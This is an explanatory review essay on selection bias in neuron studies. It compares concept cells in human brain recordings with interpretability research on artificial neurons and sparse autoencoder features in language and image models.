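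In Waydo and colleagues' data, lowering the threshold from five to three standard deviations roughly doubled the response share. But 0.54 and 26 percent differ by a factor of nearly 50, so a modest change in threshold isn't enough to explain the gap, and the two figures may measure different things. The results also depend heavily on how selectivity is defined. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* classifies a unit as selective if it responds significantly more to one of the study's pictures than to all the others, and 45 percent of hippocampal units and 53 percent of entorhinal units qualify. Under the stricter 2005 rule, only 13 percent of units responded to any picture.

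Spike sorting could also contribute. Merging spikes from several neurons into one unit lowers measured selectivity, so it can't explain why the 2005 units were so selective. It could have affected the 2015 study, but Valdez and colleagues analysed well-isolated neurons, which should limit this problem. However, requiring good isolation can favour neurons that fire often, and the Aniston unit fired only about once every 35 seconds when nothing on the screen was driving it. A sample without such neurons would contain fewer concept cells.

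The choice of pictures could also matter. More neurons may respond to familiar people than to unfamiliar ones, and the 2005 experimenters interviewed their patients to find subjects the patients knew well. This should have made responses more common in the 2005 study, but they were less common. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to apply both definitions of a response to the same neurons.

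### Films without screening

Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, recorded 2,286 units from 29 patients who watched the whole of an 83-minute film, *500 Days of Summer*, rather than pictures chosen to suit the neurons. They labelled each frame with the main characters in view, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether the film had just cut to another shot or scene.

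Gerken and colleagues first looked for a conventional response, a change in a unit's firing after a character appeared. An appearance counted if the character had been off screen for at least a second and then stayed on for at least a second. Only 46 units (2 percent) responded to Summer, one of the two leads. By contrast, more than half of the 373 parahippocampal units responded to cuts between camera shots.

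They then trained a recurrent neural network to identify what was on the screen from the firing of all the units. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The scores for the three main characters were between 0.23 and 0.32, while most individual units did little better than chance. Units with a conventional response were important to the network's performance on cuts, but much of the information about characters came from units that the conventional test had classified as unresponsive.

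The decoding result is good evidence that discarding unresponsive neurons loses information about people, as Insanally and colleagues found for sounds in rats. But the scores are modest, and the network used units from all 29 patients, about 79 per patient on average, which Gerken and colleagues combined by aligning them to the same film frames. The units may also have responded to things that tended to accompany a character, such as a voice or a familiar setting.

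The shortage of selective neurons is weaker evidence against concept cells than it might seem. In the 2008 hippocampal data, the average picture activated 0.26 percent of units. At that rate, a given character would activate about 6 of 2,286 units. If the code is sparse, an experimenter who doesn't screen should find very few neurons for any one character.

### Questions with pre-screened pictures

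Screening remains common. A 2026 example in *Nature* is Bausch, Niediek and colleagues' *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients to learn how the brain remembers both an item and the situation in which it appeared. For each session, they chose four pictures that neurons had responded to selectively in an earlier screening. On each trial, the patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", then saw two of the pictures and chose the one that best answered it.

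Of the 3,109 neurons, 597 (19 percent) fired differently depending on the picture. Bausch and colleagues say they expected many such neurons because of how they had selected the pictures. If four unselected pictures each drove 0.26 percent of units, together they would drive only about 1 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the statistical tests differ, but the 19 percent can't serve as an estimate for arbitrary pictures.

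The firing of 6.4 percent of neurons varied with the question, and some of these neurons also varied with the picture. Bausch and colleagues hadn't screened the questions, so this share doesn't have the same bias. Most picture neurons (524 of 597) showed no overall effect of the question, which suggests that the brain keeps items and contexts largely separate.

Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, but screening may have made such neurons seem rarer than they are. A neuron that responds to a train only when the question is about brightness would probably not respond to the train during an ordinary screening, so it wouldn't help get that picture chosen for the experiment. Still, this bias would have to be very large for combination neurons to be as common as the picture neurons.

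### The case for local and distributed codes

Supporters of local coding emphasise that some neurons respond to the same person in different forms. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a hippocampal neuron that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, which have no visual feature in common. The neuron also fired weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and the Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. Supporters can reply that the Aniston neuron represents something that links the two actresses, such as the series or a memory of watching it.

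Collins and Jin also answer the objection that a local code wastes neurons. They estimate that a synapse, a connection between two neurons, stores about one bit of information, and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If everything a person knows about a friend amounts to 10,000 bits, storing it takes about one neuron's worth of synapses whichever code the brain uses, so giving the friend a dedicated neuron adds little to the number of neurons needed. Because their theory also requires a separate distributed population, finding information spread across many neurons does not refute it.

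This position is difficult to test. Almost any two things that drive a neuron have some connection in the patient's memory, so a supporter can describe nearly any selective neuron as a neuron for one concept. To test the position, someone would have to predict from the patient's memories which other pictures will drive the neuron and which will not.

Supporters of distributed coding can accept that selective neurons exist and still deny that each one stands for one thing. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports that some of the 3,173 neurons recorded in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to objects with similar high-level visual features. Such a neuron could respond to many pictures of one person because the pictures look alike, and also to strangers who resemble that person. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in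 populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units while patients saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the units' combined activity could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. Both results show that many neurons together carry information about what a picture contains, but neither explains why a few neurons respond to written and spoken names.

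The evidence favours a sparse code for strong responses, in which most neurons respond very rarely but probably to more than one thing. It doesn't show that weaker responses are sparse. Magyar and Collins point out that a single neuron can have sparse strong responses and dense weaker ones. Suppose a neuron fires about 2 spikes per second to most pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 spikes per second to one picture in a thousand. By the five-standard-deviation rule, it responds to 0.1 percent of pictures and looks like a concept cell. But its activity ratio is about 0.75, which gives a sparseness score of only 0.25, typical of a dense code. If the small differences in its ordinary firing depend on the picture, a decoder could use them, along with those of other neurons, even for the 999 pictures that fall below the response threshold.

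## Selective reporting of artificial neurons

An artificial neuron is a number that a network computes for each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every neuron's value on every input, including zeros, so they won't miss a neuron because it is small, distant or quiet. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that researchers can also test these neurons on many more images than they could show an animal.

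Selection comes later, when researchers decide which neurons to study, which inputs to illustrate them with, which explanations to keep and which examples to publish. Neurons that are easy to describe have an advantage at each step.

Some studies exclude neurons below a minimum level of activity, much as spike sorting does. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Many of its neurons never activated, so they analysed only those active on at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs. That rule also removes any neuron that responds only to something rare. But anyone can still count the excluded neurons, because they remain in the network.

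Other studies look for neurons with a property that tends to accompany clear interpretations. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* compares five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from a different random starting point. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across versions. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, but they reveal little about the other 95 to 99 percent.

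### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided choosing neurons by trying to explain all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and writes a short explanation.
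2. GPT-4 reads only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, for every token in a set of excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A thousand would be 0.33 percent of the total. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.55 percent. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

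OpenAI published the explanations and scores for every neuron, so readers could see how rare good explanations were. The announcement also says that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things and can't be summed up in a phrase. The figure of about half a percent is therefore only the share of neurons that one method could explain in 2023.

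A high score is also weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems, because the test included few difficult cases. Each score came from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but whose explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation wrongly includes 2001, but this lowers the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five will is about 0.5 percent.

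To look for such errors, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model wrote phrases that fitted the explanation and placed them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other phrases that activated the neuron. Only 64 percent of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and only 50 percent of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and to one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not to one about Thursday.

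This test counted any value above zero as activation, however weak, while GPT-4 had seen only strong activations when it wrote the explanations. Some explanations may therefore describe a neuron's strong activations quite well, even though they don't describe everything the neuron does.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, also found that predictions can get a modest positive score without any understanding of what the neuron responds to. In OpenAI's files, the five top excerpts come before the random ones. A rule based only on this order, not on the explanation or the text, scored 0.227 for 400 sampled neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score, and does not conclude that published rankings of explanations are wrong.

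Newer methods keep much of this design. *ADAG* (2026) still uses a language model to describe a neuron from excerpts that activate it, with the activating tokens marked, but adds a separate prompt to describe how the neuron affects the text that follows. *NeuronScope* (2026), which tries to explain polysemantic neurons, still scores explanations by correlation on held-out text.

Some recent work reports how much of a model's behaviour its findings cover. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of 2 to 128 neurons that account for a model's prediction on a prompt, and tests each group by removing or keeping it. It then adds groups in order of how many new prompts they explain. The first 10,000 groups explain 9.94 percent of prompts, so readers who see a few striking groups also know that about 90 percent of prompts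 remain unexplained.

### Neurons that never activate

Artificial networks also have an equivalent of silent neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in OPT use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron is active when its value is above zero. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, drawn from sources including encyclopedia articles, legal texts, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on any of this text.

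Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The same early layers also contained very selective neurons. The largest model had 5,351 "token detectors", which respond to nearly every occurrence of a few related tokens, such as "school" and "schools", and to almost nothing else.

Leaving out dead neurons makes such detectors seem more common than they are, as happens when silent neurons in the brain are left out. If 70 percent of a layer's neurons are dead and 10 percent are detectors, a third of the active neurons are detectors.

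Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. The calculation used earlier for spikes gives a rough upper limit on how often these neurons activate. If activations occur at random, a neuron that stays at zero for 20 million tokens could still activate about once every 7 million tokens, or 150,000 times in a trillion. Text on one subject tends to come in long stretches, so the true limit is higher.

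Researchers studying an artificial network have an advantage over those recording with an electrode. They can read a dead neuron's value before ReLU sets it to zero, which shows how close it came to activating, and they can search for an input that activates it. They also know that a neuron at zero adds nothing to the network's output, so they can ignore the dead neurons when explaining how the model handles those 20 million tokens.

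The test for dead neurons doesn't carry over directly to most current models. As *Prox* (2026) notes, models such as Qwen3 and Llama-3 use a design called SwiGLU instead of ReLU. It multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through the function

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For an input of −5, this activation function gives about −0.03, whereas ReLU gives exactly 0. The number of dead neurons therefore depends on how small a value counts as inactive, just as the number of silent neurons in a brain depends on the firing rate chosen as the cutoff.

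Some recent models produce activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that, on average, 92.73 percent of the activations it measured in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, are zero. That average doesn't show how many neurons are dead, because the same few neurons could be active for every token.

The level of activity is also partly a design choice. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, penalized activity during training and got more than 99 percent of activations to be zero, with a negligible effect on performance. Low activity in an artificial network is therefore weak evidence about how sparse the brain's code is.

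### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually illustrate a neuron by showing the inputs that activate it most, which can make it look far more selective than it is. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests one neuron in an image network on 10,000 images, 100 of which show butterflies.

| Activation | Butterflies | Other images | Share that are butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
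| 90 to 100 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 60 to 90 | 21 | 99 | 18% |
| 30 to 60 | 30 | 870 | 3% |
| Above 0, up to 30 | 25 | 3,030 | 1% |
| 0 | 15 | 5,900 | 0.3% |

Nine of the top ten images show butterflies, so a figure showing only those ten would suggest that the neuron detects butterflies. But 15 butterfly images don't activate the neuron at all, and 94 percent of the images that raise its activation above 30 show something else. If the average activation in each range is the range's midpoint, butterflies account for about 4 percent of the neuron's total activity.

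The neuron does carry some information about butterflies, since its average activation is 41.6 for them and 9.3 for other images. A group with a higher average is heavily overrepresented among the highest activations, and the top ten images show only those.

A common selectivity index uses these averages:

index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the average activation for the class that activates the neuron most and m₂ is the average for everything else. It is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. The invented neuron scores 0.63.

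Gale and colleagues compared several such measures on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had proposed in 2015 calling a neuron an object detector if more than three-quarters of the 60 images that activate it most show the same thing. Gale and colleagues calculated a version of this share, called precision, for most neurons in AlexNet's later layers, using images the network had classified correctly. Of 2,239 neurons in one layer, 14 (under 1 percent) had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 (about two-thirds) had a selectivity index above 0.9, so how many could be called highly selective depended on the measure.

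Of the 60 images that activated one neuron most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch images in the set, and another 72 didn't activate the neuron at all. When Gale and colleagues used the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99 percent of the images above it were not monarchs.

That last figure sounds worse than it is because only about one image in 580 was a monarch. If a threshold caught every monarch and just a tenth of the other images, 98 percent of the images it caught would still be false alarms. The low share of monarchs among the strongest activations is better evidence. Across the network, at most 8 percent of the images in a class activated a neuron more strongly than every image from other classes did.

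Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, the ones between input and output. They accept that there is no agreed threshold for calling a neuron a "detector". They also accept that earlier studies of small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence, found neurons that perfectly separated one letter or word from all others.

They also tested a popular kind of illustration, images that a program generates to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Volunteers looked at sets of these images and said whether they showed a common object. In the two hidden layers tested, only 3 to 4 percent of neurons had images in which at least 80 percent of volunteers saw one. In the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known category, the figure was 59 percent. A gallery of recognisable images from hidden layers would therefore be a very unusual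 sample.

The available labels can also make descriptions of neurons misleading. Mu and Andreas studied a scene-recognition network, counting a neuron as active only when its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. An earlier method, which picks the best single label from a list, identified one neuron as a "bullring" detector. Mu and Andreas allowed combinations of labels and found that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. The overlap between the neuron's active regions and the labelled regions rose from 5 to 17 percent, so most of the mismatch remained even with the better description.

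They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated ones. A random sample supports conclusions about the whole layer, but here only about each neuron's highest activations.

### One neuron, several meanings

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

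Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly selected neurons across four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, each of which would look convincing on its own.

To check how easily people see patterns, they also had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 percent of random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, they also found one in 82 percent of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 numbers. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore not evidence that an individual neuron has a special role.

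Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so these sentences differ from one dataset to the next.

A broader dataset should help avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape it because each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It also studies only neurons that predict a particular next token, on the expectation that they behave more consistently than others. This is a reasonable defence of its claims about those neurons, but the paper leaves their behaviour below their maximum range to future work.

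### Whether selective neurons matter more

Concentrating on selective neurons would be easier to justify if the network's performance depended mostly on them. To test this, researchers can ablate a neuron by fixing its output, usually at zero, and then measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared each neuron's selectivity index with the damage from ablating it. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one that classified small photographs, so ablating the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed none.

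These results concern overall accuracy, which can stay almost the same even when accuracy on a single class drops sharply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

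Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective neurons caused larger accuracy drops in the worst-affected class. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes is itself a form of selection, since some class will usually lose a little accuracy by chance. But chance would not explain why the affected classes matched what the neurons responded to. Removing a waterfall neuron, for instance, lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs.

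Ablation has a more basic limit. If several neurons do the same job, removing one has little effect, even if the job is essential. And a network that has learned to rely on a selective neuron might have managed without one if its training had gone differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

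loss = classification error − α × average selectivity index.

A positive α rewards selective neurons, and a negative α discourages them. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Another network kept its accuracy when its average selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and lost around 2 percent when it was cut by a factor of about 20. Encouraging selectivity made every network tested worse.

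A trained network can use its selective neurons for particular classes, as the bed neuron shows, but similar networks can perform well with hardly any selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos cite Insanally and colleagues' rat recordings as related evidence from the brain, because neurons without an obvious response also carried information in those recordings. Leavitt and Morcos tested only selectivity for whole classes in image classifiers, so a neuron that is selective for edges or textures could still be necessary.

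Huang and colleagues tested whether explained neurons in language models have the effects that their explanations suggest. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If one neuron represents the year, replacing its value with its value from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations in this way. This could happen if the year were spread across many neurons that each contributed a little.

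### Testing selectivity against chance

A search through thousands of neurons will turn up some that look selective by chance. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) worked out how selective the most selective neuron should look if no neuron had a special relationship with any concept. They used emergency department records to study TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as the one for transport accidents.

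They first measured how much information each of the model's 2,304 neurons carried about each concept. They then defined

surprisal = −log(share of neurons that carry at least as much information about the concept),

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / total surprisal for all concepts.

Some neuron has to rank first for every concept, even one that the model ignores, so a high surprisal proves little. If the neuron's rankings for different concepts are independent, the chance that its selectivity for a given concept reaches s is

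P = (1 − s)^(C − 1),

where C is the number of concepts. With 20 concepts, a selectivity of 0.4 has a probability of about 0.00006 for any one pair of neuron and concept. But there are 46,080 pairs, so about three should reach 0.4 by chance. Knauer and Rodner corrected for the number of pairs before calling any result significant.

Knauer and Rodner did this for four prediction tasks, testing the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each. Two of the four pairs were significant. For transfers to intensive care, a neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital conditions, and for hospital admissions, another had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. A third neuron's selectivity of 0.53 could easily have arisen by chance. The fourth neuron had the highest possible surprisal, 7.74, but a selectivity of only 0.30. Most neurons in the model were neither salient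 nor selective, and none was found that responded almost exclusively to one concept.

The correction is only as reliable as its assumption of independence, which is one of the study's stated limitations. The intensive-care neuron had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital conditions, so it ranked about fifth. Its selectivity of 0.73 implies that all the other concepts together added only 2.3, or about 0.1 each, where chance predicts about 1. The neuron therefore ranked near the bottom for almost every other concept. It may be specialised, but a neuron whose value hardly varies would also rank near the bottom for most concepts, and could look selective because of one chance result.

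## Selection among learned features

Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, which makes them poor units for explaining a network. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. The directions interfere only slightly if few of the concepts occur in any one piece of text. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find such directions. The features it learns are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the training favours some kinds of feature over others before anyone decides which to report.

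### How the training selects

Researchers first run text through a language model and record the activations of one layer, which gives a list of numbers, x, for every token. The autoencoder calculates a strength f for each feature, replacing negative values with zero, and then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a feature's direction, with length 1, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that determine the strengths, to minimise the average of

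loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that only a few features are active for each token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

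A simple case shows what the penalty leaves out. Suppose a concept adds an amount a to the activations, along a direction perpendicular to all the others. The strength that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2, so the autoencoder ignores weak signals and understates strong ones. Each time the concept appears, having a feature for it lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens,

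value of the feature = p × (a − λ/2)²,

where p is the share of tokens in which the concept appears. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 2 in one token per 1,000 is worth about 18 times as much as a concept of strength 4 in one token per 100,000. An autoencoder with room for only one of them would learn the weaker, more common one. What the language model later does with either concept has no effect on the choice.

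An electrode also favours active neurons, but it records neurons that already exist, whereas an autoencoder partly constructs its units. Suppose a network represents the word "the" and the topic of physics as two perpendicular directions, each with strength a. Using separate features for the two gives a penalty of 2λa. A single feature for "the" in physics texts, pointing along the diagonal, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λa. With enough room in its dictionary (its full set of features), the autoencoder will tend to learn the combined feature even if the network represents the word and the topic separately.

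Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic found something similar in a small language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they describe over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. They accept that the penalty may be partly responsible, but think the network itself probably uses some of these combinations, because a dedicated feature allows sharper predictions about which word follows "the" in a physics text.

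Training from different random starting values also changes which features an autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across different starting values. If each dictionary were a random draw from one fixed set of true features, that overlap would imply a set of about 440,000, and the two dictionaries would be like two electrodes that pick up different cells in the same tissue. But the overlap would be just as low if many of the features were products of the starting values. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features a model uses.

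Some features do recur across training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on two copies of their model that had started from different random values, and a feature for Arabic script in one closely matched a feature in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations. But they chose this feature because it was easy to analyse, so the match is weak evidence that a typical feature would recur.

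### Dead features

Some features in a trained dictionary are "dead", meaning they are never active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the proportion of dead features rose steeply with autoencoder size. The table compares these autoencoders with the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely and with OpenAI's largest.

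| Language model | Features in the dictionary | Counted as dead if inactive on | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's small model | 4,096 | 100 million examples | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 10 million tokens | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 10 million tokens | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 10 million tokens | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 10 million tokens | 7% |

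A dead feature is an unused slot in the autoencoder's dictionary, whereas a silent neuron in a brain or a dead neuron in a language model is part of the network under study. Leaving dead features out of a report therefore hides nothing about the language model, but it matters for claims about the dictionary's size, since only about 12 million of the 34 million features are in use. The main drawback of dead features is that the empty slots could have held concepts the autoencoder failed to learn.

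The low figure for GPT-4 suggests that dead features are largely a training fault. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. To prevent this, they set the weights that detect each feature equal to its direction at the start of training, and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applies the method to numerical summaries of scientific abstracts, reports dead features only in its sparsest setting, and all of them became active by the end of training.

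Some "dead" features may activate rarely. By the calculation used earlier for spikes, a feature that is inactive for 10 million tokens could still activate about once every 3.3 million tokens.

Removing dead features doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the 2023 experiment on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same detecting weights, and on one input 95 percent of them were active at once. The direction they shared also appeared with other random starting points, so it probably reflects something in the model, but Nanda could not work out what. Bricken and colleagues had a smaller group of extremely rare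 features, 292 of 4,096, and excluded it from their analysis along with the 168 dead ones.

### Concepts too rare to learn

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They also looked for features representing particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that concepts more common in the training text were more likely to have one. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Researchers would need roughly a billion live features to find one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

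This is much like how a minimum spike count excludes quiet neurons, except that a concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A search for a New York City feature would then fail even though the dictionary contains the information.

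Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as frequent as others. Four current designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance in these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

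An autoencoder can rebuild activations well while missing most of their components because a few components produce most of the activity. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of components account for about 55 percent of all activity. Spikes in the rat auditory cortex were similarly concentrated in a small minority of neurons.

Even when every direction was equally frequent, only TopK recovered nearly all of them (99.9 percent). The other three designs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions.

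### What the features fail to rebuild

The error, x − x̂, contains whatever a dictionary leaves out. Researchers can calculate it exactly for any token, whereas neuroscientists have to estimate the number of "dark neurons" from anatomy. The error is often substantial. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to 35 percent was unexplained.

Another way to measure the error is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and see how much worse the language model's predictions become. Bricken and colleagues calculated

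share recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal prediction loss, Lᵣ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Their main dictionary recovered 79 percent, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

This measure can overstate how good a reconstruction is. If the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 scores 98.2 percent, but a language model may need a great deal of training to lower its loss from 2.18 to 2. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scored 98.2 percent on GPT-4, but they found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute.

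A larger dictionary reduces the error but may never remove it. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their results much better if it levelled off above zero, which could mean that some activity is noise or has a structure that sparse directions can't capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error in language models from Google and Meta using a weighted sum of the original activations. The sum typically predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent between autoencoders. This should not be possible if the error were just noise. A similar sum predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's size in most layers.

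The autoencoders' errors are therefore systematic, and the larger autoencoders did worst on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part of the error contains features that a larger dictionary could learn. The unpredictable part seems different, because in the middle layers it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token didn't change. New autoencoders trained on it also produced less interpretable features.

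Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't dismiss the unpredictable part as irrelevant to the model, even though an explanation built only from features leaves it out.

### Features that are active too often

Autoencoders also learn some dense features that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. The texts that activate a dense feature may have little in common, so the feature is hard to describe from examples. Researchers have worried that dense features are mere by-products of training.

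Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active features, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. Dense features therefore reflect something in the language model's activity, although this test doesn't show that each one has a meaning.

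Sun and colleagues found meanings for several groups of dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is information a model needs all the time. Others make the model more or less likely to continue with a particular letter. One of these was active on 16 percent of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affected most, 98 began with R. Someone looking only at the texts that activate this feature could easily miss the pattern, because it is in the output.

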